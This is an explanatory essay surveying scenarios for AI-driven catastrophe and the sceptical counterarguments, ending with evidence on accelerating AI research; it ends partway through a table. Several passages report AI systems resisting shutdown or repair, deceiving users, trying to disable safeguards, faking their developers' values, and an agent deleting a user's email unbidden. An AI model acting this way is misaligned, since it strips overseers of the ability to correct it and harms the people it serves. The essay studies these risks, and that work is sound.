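Much of what happens on this route is intended, though often by people rather than AI. Under Ward and colleagues' test, a company that replaces its staff with AI doesn't intend humanity's loss of influence, because it would make the same choice if that loss were certain anyway. But a government that bans protests once it no longer needs taxpayers does intend to disempower its own citizens, though perhaps not the rest of humanity. It would have no reason to impose the ban if its citizens were certain to be powerless without it.

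The accounts differ more in what the AI intends. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system could do exactly what its operator asked, so none has to intend any part of humanity's loss of control. The companies in the Production Web begin the same way, but once they defend their facilities against a shutdown, they intend at least to keep people from stopping them. Once the systems in Christiano's first part resist repair, they likewise intend to keep people from regaining control. In all of these accounts, any deaths from the loss of land, water or air are a side effect.

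In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported researchers' warnings that preparation for gradual disempowerment should begin now. Companies and governments that read such warnings and carry on as before would be knowingly accepting the risk, even if they did not intend the result. In Critch and Russell's classification, that is closer to wilful indifference than to an accident.

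## The view that accidents, misuse and accumulated damage will cause a collapse

In the gradual view, the economy and the state keep working while people lose their influence over them, but both might instead stop working. Some researchers expect AI to contribute to a breakdown of society through malfunctions, people using it as a weapon, or years of smaller damage. In most of these accounts, no AI seeks power, though some of the people involved do.

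### Small harms that add up

Researchers usually treat existential risk separately from AI's social risks, such as disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Kasirzadeh gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google to speak openly about the technology's dangers. In 2023 he told CNN that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, because hers were not "existentially serious".

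Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because enough social harm could itself end in an existential catastrophe. Her *decisive hypothesis* is the conventional view that an abrupt event does the damage, as in the paperclip story. Her *accumulative hypothesis* is that smaller disruptions wear society down until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the build-up to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. (The distinction has since had other uses: Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, turns it against a model of how humanity might survive AI.)

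Kasirzadeh describes the route in four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It begins with a *perturbation*, such as a software bug in one AI model. The fault next *spreads through a network*, because other systems rely on that model's output. The errors then *cascade*, growing as more systems build on them or feed them back to their source. Finally, the whole system crosses a *threshold* and changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under rising pressure.

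A small electricity grid shows why the last stage can be sudden. Suppose five power stations, each able to supply 100 megawatts, share a city's demand equally. When demand is 390 megawatts, one station can fail and the other four will carry 97.5 each. Over several years, demand rises to 410. Nobody notices a problem, because each station is carrying only 82. But the next time one fails, the other four need to supply 102.5 each, so they shut down too and the city loses power.

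In Kasirzadeh's account, AI can use up society's spare capacity over many years and then cause the failure that makes it collapse. She allows for partial recoveries between shocks, but Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback loops she describes only make matters worse.

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants help to run most homes and cities. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved:

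- **Manipulation.** Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Each successful deception leaves its victim easier to deceive again.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is real.
- **Surveillance and lost trust.** Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves because they assume that somebody is watching.
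- **Economic destabilization.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.
- **Rights infringement.** Governments and companies use AI to profile people unfairly, and those people have little means of challenging it.

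A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make small errors, make larger ones as conditions change. Every government is busy with its own crisis, so nobody organises a global response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

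The build-up is easy to believe because several of these harms already exist on a smaller scale. Kasirzadeh cites the Polish government's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups, for example. The last step, to a permanent collapse, is harder to accept. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, and answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be worldwide but not much of a reason to expect it to be permanent, and the world recovered from the economic shock of COVID-19.

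Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need a separate explanation. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could cause extinction, or even an irreversible collapse.

Extinction looks especially unlikely unless someone intends it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, and two colleagues looked for ways AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that none of the scenarios they found could happen by accident. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. But the team studied only extinction, and a collapse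 that left survivors could still be an existential catastrophe if they never rebuilt.

Kasirzadeh's story also involves intent. She calls the cyberattack "orchestrated" but doesn't say who orders it. Some person or AI must mean to cut off the power, though under Ward and colleagues' test the attacker need not intend the collapse that follows.

This route and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse because both begin with many years in which AI spreads and people's position gets worse. However, gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse, whereas in the 2040 scenario the AI systems fail along with everything else. A country whose automated hospitals and banks had stopped working would urgently need its people again, so a collapse might even reverse disempowerment, though it would do terrible harm. The early signs of accumulated damage would be worse outages, crashes and unrest, whereas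 disempowerment might advance during a long boom.

Kasirzadeh proposes guarding against decisive risks with central control of the kind that governments apply to nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development and plans for a joint emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches. She also wants people who study social harms to work with those who study catastrophes, because damage that spans both fields may otherwise go unnoticed.

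It is hard to know when to raise the alarm. An engineer can calculate that the grid in the earlier example becomes unsafe above 400 megawatts, but nobody has a similar figure for public trust or political stability. Kasirzadeh says that finding such thresholds and estimating how smaller risks combine are still open problems.

### Accidents that spread too fast to stop

A sudden accident can happen in a society that isn't already falling apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes failures in which several AI systems interact and quickly destabilise infrastructure, markets or sources of information. No single system has to pursue a harmful goal. These failures usually have an identifiable trigger, although the weakness it exposes may have built up over years.

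Chin connects such failures with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". A system is complex when its parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and tightly coupled when trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a system that is both, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster even though every part seems to work as intended.

Critch and Russell use the 2010 Flash Crash as an example of diffused responsibility. On 6 May that year, bad economic news from Europe had unsettled American markets, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then used an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. The firm meant to sell its contracts and did not need a crash to do so. Traders who profit from price differences spread the disruption to other markets within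 minutes. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

Selling by high-speed algorithms deepened the fall. According to Chin, leading share indices dropped and rebounded in less than half an hour. Firms had taken years to adopt automated trading, so this was another slow build-up that ended abruptly.

However, the Flash Crash differed from an existential catastrophe in many ways. Nobody died, and people stayed in charge of the markets. The exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and CME Group (2010), which ran the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the recovery did follow the pause. Exchanges can also cancel trades that were clearly mistakes, but a missile strike can't be undone. Investors had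 a reason to buy, because the companies whose shares had fallen still had working factories and paying customers. The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated systems can produce a sudden failure that nobody planned, but it is very weak evidence on whether such a failure could be permanent.

AI might make accidents larger because many organisations could rely on the same model. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may then become correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. Suppose ten countries each use AI to run their power grid, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. If all ten countries use the same model, and one shared flaw causes every failure, the chance is 1%. The real figure would be somewhere in between, since some countries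 might never meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. But a country that counted on its neighbours for emergency power could be much less safe than it believed.

Of the possible accidents, war has the clearest path to mass death. If governments let AI systems respond to attacks, two systems could escalate a crisis before leaders could talk. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behaved as opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and the conflict sped up when each side found the other's threats credible. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made concessions or withdrew. A few games included a strategic nuclear attack.

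A model may act more recklessly in a simulation than it would advise in a real crisis, and its behavior in the simulation matters only if leaders let AI decide or rely heavily on its advice when they have minutes to act. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND researchers described six ways AI could cause the next big war and judged that it probably won't.

### People who use AI to cause a disaster

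Biological weapons are the usual example of catastrophic misuse. Chin says AI would mainly make some steps easier for people who already want to do harm. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, concluded that the attacker had specialist knowledge and highly sophisticated equipment. The worry is that AI could let people with much less of either attempt something worse.

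Researchers have disagreed about how much AI helps attackers. Chin cites an earlier review that found no good evidence that public language models significantly increased the risk, and later work that found recent models could give motivated attackers significant guidance. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have put too much faith in tacit knowledge (practical skill that people supposedly learn only by doing) as a barrier, and may therefore have created a false sense of security.

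Very few people want to kill everyone, which limits misuse as a route to extinction. But an attacker with a smaller aim could still start a collapse. In a society as fragile as the one Kasirzadeh imagines, an attack meant to kill thousands might set off blackouts, panic and fighting that kill many more, because accumulated damage would have left people unable to contain the effects.

### Everything going wrong at once

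Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used to expect a catastrophe roughly like the one in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, but with AI scheming earlier. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he says he now expects something messier, which he compares to the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

His scenario depends on developers being able to control their AI systems well enough to get enormous value from them, but having no reliable way to control superintelligence. The systems regularly deceive their users and try to switch off safeguards. People put up with this because the attempts are minor or get caught, and because the systems are so good at coding.

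The step from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. That is slow enough for people to go on making the important decisions, but fast enough that they make them under great pressure. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so none of them wants to pause. Hobbhahn calls the result a powder keg and lists five ways it could explode:

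- Countries go to war because one of them has gained a lead in AI, or seems about to.
- A country or a malicious group uses AI to cause harm on a large scale, for example with a new pandemic.
- One company becomes too powerful for any government to restrain, and seizes control.
- One country gains a decisive strategic advantage and does the same.
- A misaligned AI takes over.

Only the last of these involves an AI that intends to take power. In the two before it, people intend to take power. A war could start without anyone wanting a catastrophe. Hobbhahn thinks that each decision along the way would be understandable given what the person making it knew, and that afterwards everybody would blame somebody else.

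He finds his own story unsatisfying because it has no single problem for people to work on. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five failures has an independent 10% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 41%. Eliminating one of them lowers it only to 34%, but halving the chance of all five lowers it to 23%. Since the race between companies and countries makes every one of them worse, slowing the race might do more good than solving any one problem. One reader similarly argued that better coordination would help with many of the failures at once but, given past rivalries between great powers, had little confidence that it would happen.

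Another reader objected that the story leaves out warning shots, arguing that the public would demand change if a misaligned AI killed dozens of people in one incident. Hobbhahn replied that by then even severe loss of life would seem small compared with the benefits of AI. The reader's own example of nuclear power suggests that either could be right, because French voters have accepted its risks while German and Italian voters rejected them.

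### A moderately capable AI against a careless world

Stories about AI takeover are usually about whether a brilliant AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. Ihor Kendiukhov, writing in March 2026, thinks researchers should also consider whether a moderately capable AI could defeat an incompetent civilisation. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) begins with embarrassing incidents at AI companies. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward used in training, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that its graders had marked down. The team was asleep and found out only when the training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting her messages.

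Kendiukhov imagines AI systems slightly above human level working with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The systems can do science well but can't rapidly improve themselves, so the work is slow and needs many experiments. Some of it is public. Some people object but have no power, and those who could intervene are busy or have heard that the danger is exaggerated. Elsewhere, a minister orders a company to switch off its safety filters because they are hurting industry, and another company skips a safety technique that would add 2% to its costs.

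These AI systems have harmful goals, so the scenario is partly an intended takeover. It differs from MIRI's scenario because people help the systems openly, some because they agree with them and others to make money, so the systems don't need to outwit anyone.

The episodes at OpenAI and Meta are evidence of carelessness, but the stakes in both were low, so they are weaker evidence that governments would ignore an AI that was visibly helping to make a weapon. Kendiukhov would presumably reply that people have already played down warnings about AI. He mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who says the company's human resources department called his security concerns unconstructive before OpenAI fired him. Kendiukhov still expects superintelligence to kill everyone who survives the earlier period.

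### Whether a disaster would stop AI first

A reader of Kendiukhov's essay argued that disasters of this kind might end AI development before they ended humanity. AI research needs chip factories, electricity, working software and large amounts of data. Killing every human is very hard, particularly without superintelligence, but disrupting a few chip factories and laboratories is much easier. Many possible disasters could therefore halt AI development and still leave survivors.

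In the reader's example, AI programs become good at hacking but stay bad at writing secure code. They fill the internet with scams, viruses and faulty software until it is almost unusable. The tools for training AI contain hidden code that steals computing power, and anyone who wants reliable text has to go to a library. Rumours spread that AI errors have got into the latest chip designs. People return to pen and paper, and chip production mostly stops. The damage limits itself because AI depends on the systems it is breaking, and nobody can do much large-scale AI research without them.

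This is a strong reply to scenarios in which many mediocre systems cause trouble over several years. It doesn't help much against an engineered pandemic, because the disease, once released, would spread without further help from AI. The halt also might not last. Survivors who rebuilt the chip factories would face the same choice again, though they might be more careful the second time. Kendiukhov shares the hope that a damaging near miss will frighten people into acting competently, and thinks most futures in which humanity survives include one.

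The reply also depends on the disaster coming early. If Hobbhahn is right that superintelligence could follow transformative AI within six months to three years, the damage may not have time to build up. And once AI could run its own power stations and chip factories, a collapse of human society would no longer stop it.

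## The view that none of these routes is likely

Every route to catastrophe needs several things to go wrong, and sceptics doubt that enough of them will. Some expect AI to stop improving before it becomes dangerous. Others expect people to keep control of it, or expect it to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. These arguments count against different routes, so a good reason to dismiss a robot takeover may not apply to a slow decline.

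In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work out what a sceptic has to believe, though they aren't sceptics themselves. They start from the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises must be false, and they describe four main ways this could happen. Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban could stop AI from becoming powerful enough. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and shut down any system that tried.

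They consider the next few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. An AI that ruled the world but left people free in their private lives wouldn't count.

### Scientific barriers

Intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising, which is one reason to expect a barrier. Learning, planning and using language are different abilities, and improving each might never produce a mind that is superior overall. Language models also learn from human writing, which is limited, and they may learn badly from text that other models produce.

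Cappelen and colleagues answer that a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence. Millions of AI systems with roughly human ability could be enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. They add that superintelligence could still come from the kind of self-improvement Bostrom describes. A shortage of human writing might delay progress for decades, but only a permanent barrier would protect people for thousands of years.

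This story has become less plausible. Even *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026), an essay arguing that an AI takeover is unlikely, describes AI as rapidly becoming superhuman at mathematics and coding. Any remaining barrier is probably in work where success is hard to check, and it would prevent a catastrophe only if the catastrophe required that kind of work.

### A ban

A ban would have to hold for a very long time. Governments could forbid AI more capable than today's, but people would dispute where the line was. They could forbid machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Controlling chips might be more practical, because the chips used to train large models are scarce and very hard to make.

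The obstacles to stopping AI development are mostly political. People disagree about the danger, AI is valuable, and a country that stops alone gives up the benefits while still facing the risk its rivals create. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could overcome these obstacles if it was clearly caused by AI and had no easy technical fix. But a small accident would change few minds, and one large enough to frighten every government is less likely. They credit the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships, but cars have kept getting bigger even though they kill over a million people a year.

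Their reasoning has the uncomfortable consequence that preventing one disaster could allow a worse one. Suppose that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nobody dies, people don't demand a ban, and in 2040 a more capable system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people who take bans seriously should prepare to use accidents to bring about bans, although they don't recommend causing any accidents. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect everyone else.

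### Harmless goals

An AI could spare humanity without loving it. For example, it might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave to explore space. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives more ordinary reasons to expect AI goals that are acceptable to people.

An AI can pursue a goal without taking every good opportunity to advance it, though the usual argument that AI will seek power depends on the assumption that it will take them. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without trying to acquire more resources. A far more capable system might tidy a house very well using a huge number of learned responses, with no tendency to look for strange new ways of keeping it tidy. Customers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Many goals are also short-term.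 Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money to improve their chess.

An AI's values might also be close enough to human ones to avoid catastrophe. People's values differ too, and a future shaped by someone else's values isn't usually a catastrophe. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving one value, such as the dislike of boredom, out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but an image generator trained on a great many faces almost never does.

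Grace concedes that a system that learned to fake its developers' values could have almost any values of its own. Cappelen and colleagues add that companies will deliberately build systems whose long-term goals conflict with some people's interests, because companies want AI workers that help them beat competitors. Like Yudkowsky, they also argue that developers would replace an AI that went away and bothered nobody.

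Grace's arguments work well against the claim that any small error in an AI's goals would be fatal, but they give little reason to rule out the slower routes. The Production Web, for example, could begin in one of the peaceful futures Grace describes, in which AI systems try to make Walmart profitable, win elections and make money on the stock market, and none of them aims to control the universe.

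### Detection and shutdown

People might learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to spot a dangerous plan, and build a shutdown button that always works. More capable AI could help them do both.

Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or the button itself, and that small risks accumulate. If safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 years would be about 63%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require an annual risk of about 1 in 20,000. Companies might also respond to any gain in safety by building something more powerful.

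This objection depends heavily on the long timescale. Over 30 years, a 0.1% annual risk adds up to only about 3%. If safeguards improved so that the risk halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because a new ability will sometimes arrive before the safeguard against it. The disagreement is largely about how often such gaps would occur and how bad they would be.

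### How the stories become a probability

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection. For each layer, they ask how likely it is to work if the previous ones have failed. If those chances are b for barriers, c for a ban, g for harmless goals and d for detection and shutdown, then

P(destruction) = (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − g) × (1 − d)

They try out several sets of guesses:

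| Outlook | Barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection and shutdown | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts in harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Given the difficulties with each story, they think the strong optimist is too confident, and they put the chance of destruction at 5% or more. Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must be 75% sure that humanity would survive if it did, to bring the chance of destruction down to 5%.

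The estimate depends on the number of layers. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. The philosopher Leonard Dung made this objection and proposed one such layer, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain the others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that they have missed much.

They also sketch how having many superintelligent systems could help. Suppose each system has a 40% chance of being friendly to people. Humanity then has a 40% chance of surviving if there is one system. If there are many systems and they bargain with each other, humanity probably survives with about 40% of the world's resources. But the systems might fight instead, and the unfriendly ones might be more capable.

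A forecaster may also count the same hope twice, because the race that prevents a ban would probably also make companies spend less on oversight. Someone who gives detection and shutdown a 50% chance should check whether their estimate would be the same if every attempt at a ban had failed.

### Whether the stories stop a slow catastrophe

Vredenburgh argues that this model fits Kasirzadeh's decisive risks but omits accumulative ones. A barrier to superintelligence does not affect the ordinary AI already running in banks, hospitals and armies.

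An accident is also less likely to prompt a ban when the damage builds up slowly. Vredenburgh's example is banking, where deregulation let banks hold smaller and smaller reserves over decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early troubles didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sturdy until it was close to failing. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing how well society would cope with shocks, as central banks now test banks.

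The stories protect unevenly against the main routes:

| Story | Intended takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Collapse from accumulated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | Stop it, if they come early enough | Stop it only if AI still can't do most people's work | Don't stop it |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Stops it while the ban holds | Stops it only if the ban comes before AI replaces people | Doesn't stop it unless the ban covers AI already in use |
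| Harmless goals | Stop it | Help people correct AI, but don't make them do so | Don't stop it |
| Detection and shutdown | Stop it, if reliable | Don't stop it, since no AI is hostile | Help with single faults, but shutdowns could spread disruption |

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they never meant to list every way humanity could perish. They allow, for example, that an AI race could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone had built a powerful AI. They also argue that their model covers slow risks because its timescale is long. If fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over several centuries, it would count as powerful enough by their definition, and scientific barriers would have failed.

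This keeps the model consistent but changes what the numbers mean. Doubts about superintelligence are no longer enough to support the first story, because a sceptic must also show that ordinary AI couldn't ruin society over hundreds of years. Someone who gave barriers a 50% chance on the narrower reading should give them less on this one. The model still leaves out a future in which humanity is comfortable but has no political power, because its definition of destruction excludes that outcome.

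Vredenburgh raises a further problem for bans. A rule against taking a serious chance of grave harm may never apply to AI, because each new product adds so little risk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this year's products make next year's harder to stop, and that a sensible rule would take this into account. They agree that politicians probably wouldn't apply it that way.

### AI as a normal technology

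Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species.

Their argument separates three stages, which Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, illustrates with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because people have to learn new skills, reorganise their work and deal with regulation.

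Slow diffusion would make a Flash Economy very unlikely and give people years to notice mistakes. It wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment, which could take decades anyway. It would also do little against a takeover that begins inside an AI company, where new tools spread fastest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to AI researchers, Narayanan remarked that their own field was having to adapt first.

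Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any one system could overpower everyone else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that a superintelligence would simply sweep aside organisations, laws and politics. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, with resilience at the centre.

Misuse is harder for Kapoor and Narayanan to dismiss. In May 2026, they acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to adopt AI. The danger then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They would rather spread defences across society than restrict who can have powerful AI. Governments can control the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and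 rivals can catch up within months. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify stricter controls.

Of the measures in their programme, resilience would help most against accumulated damage, because backups and manual alternatives are useful whatever causes a failure. It would help less against an AI that had learned how all the defences worked.

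The economic evidence available in 2026 mostly supports the skeptics. Thompson notes that employment and wages have risen even for radiologists, whose jobs once looked vulnerable. But AI has become much better at working alone. Google reported in May that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the instructions were many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code. They still accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

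Their position on AI that improves itself has shifted a little. In 2025, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that its arrival would follow the usual slow pattern. In the July 2026 talk, he said the framework holds "unless and until" some break with the past, such as self-improving AI. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, he and his colleagues were testing whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers had rejected the agents' first papers. This is good evidence about the models they tested. But a framework that holds only until AI can improve itself can't rule out the quick takeover, because people who predict that route expect AI to improve itself.

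### What unreliability prevents

Skorburg argues that AI is still too unreliable to take over. A model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but they got all five attempts right only 29% of the time.

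A takeover would need sustained success. An AI might have to run a criminal business for months without getting caught, or behave perfectly until robots could replace human workers. If a plan had 20 essential steps and each had a 95% chance of working, the whole plan would have only a 36% chance. Companies also supervise their agents closely. Skorburg cites a study of agents in use, in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

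The same arithmetic is much less reassuring when a failed attempt can be repeated. A hacker whose attack works one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. An AI seeking power could also retry any step whose failure went unnoticed. Unreliability therefore protects best against plans that one visible mistake would ruin, and hardly at all against accidents, which it makes more likely. Skorburg accepts this, and expects recoverable disasters from cyberattacks or from unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure.

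He also expects companies to close the gap, often by rebuilding work around what AI can do. The driverless taxi company Waymo started in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new, the streets formed a grid and the weather was sunny. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

Suppose a hospital similarly redesigned its records for AI, favoured the tests that AI reads well, and stopped training doctors to work without it. After ten years its mistakes would be rare, but nobody would know how to run it without AI. Skorburg thinks the most plausible existential risks come from handovers like this, which people can't easily reverse. He classes them as accumulative risk, but they look more like gradual disempowerment, because the staff can lose control of the hospital without it ever breaking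 down.

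## Whether rapid AI progress means a sudden catastrophe

How long people would have between the first noticeable harm and the point of no return depends only partly on the speed of AI progress. It also depends on how much they have come to rely on AI, how they respond to accidents, and how far ahead the leading developer is. Even so, people who expect AI to improve very quickly often expect any catastrophe to be sudden as well.

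### How quickly AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long the task takes skilled people, though the model may need only minutes.

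In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would make it ten times longer, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

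The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Measurement also gets harder as fewer tasks remain that are difficult for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

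A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean that its ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

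Progress is less clear on work that a computer can't grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

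### AI that speeds up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that help from AI probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

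The estimate is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the central figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

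If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from training AI with more computing power and partly from researchers finding better methods. If each normally contributes half and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total.

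Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model,

speed at which methods improve ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed of AI progress takes nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, which further increases the labour needed. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and employees informally report about 12 times.

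Under the same formula, a further hundredfold increase in labour would make methods improve only ten times faster unless the company also got more computing power for experiments. If the important experiments had to run for weeks, the gain would be even smaller. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

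METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They compare several methods:

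| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
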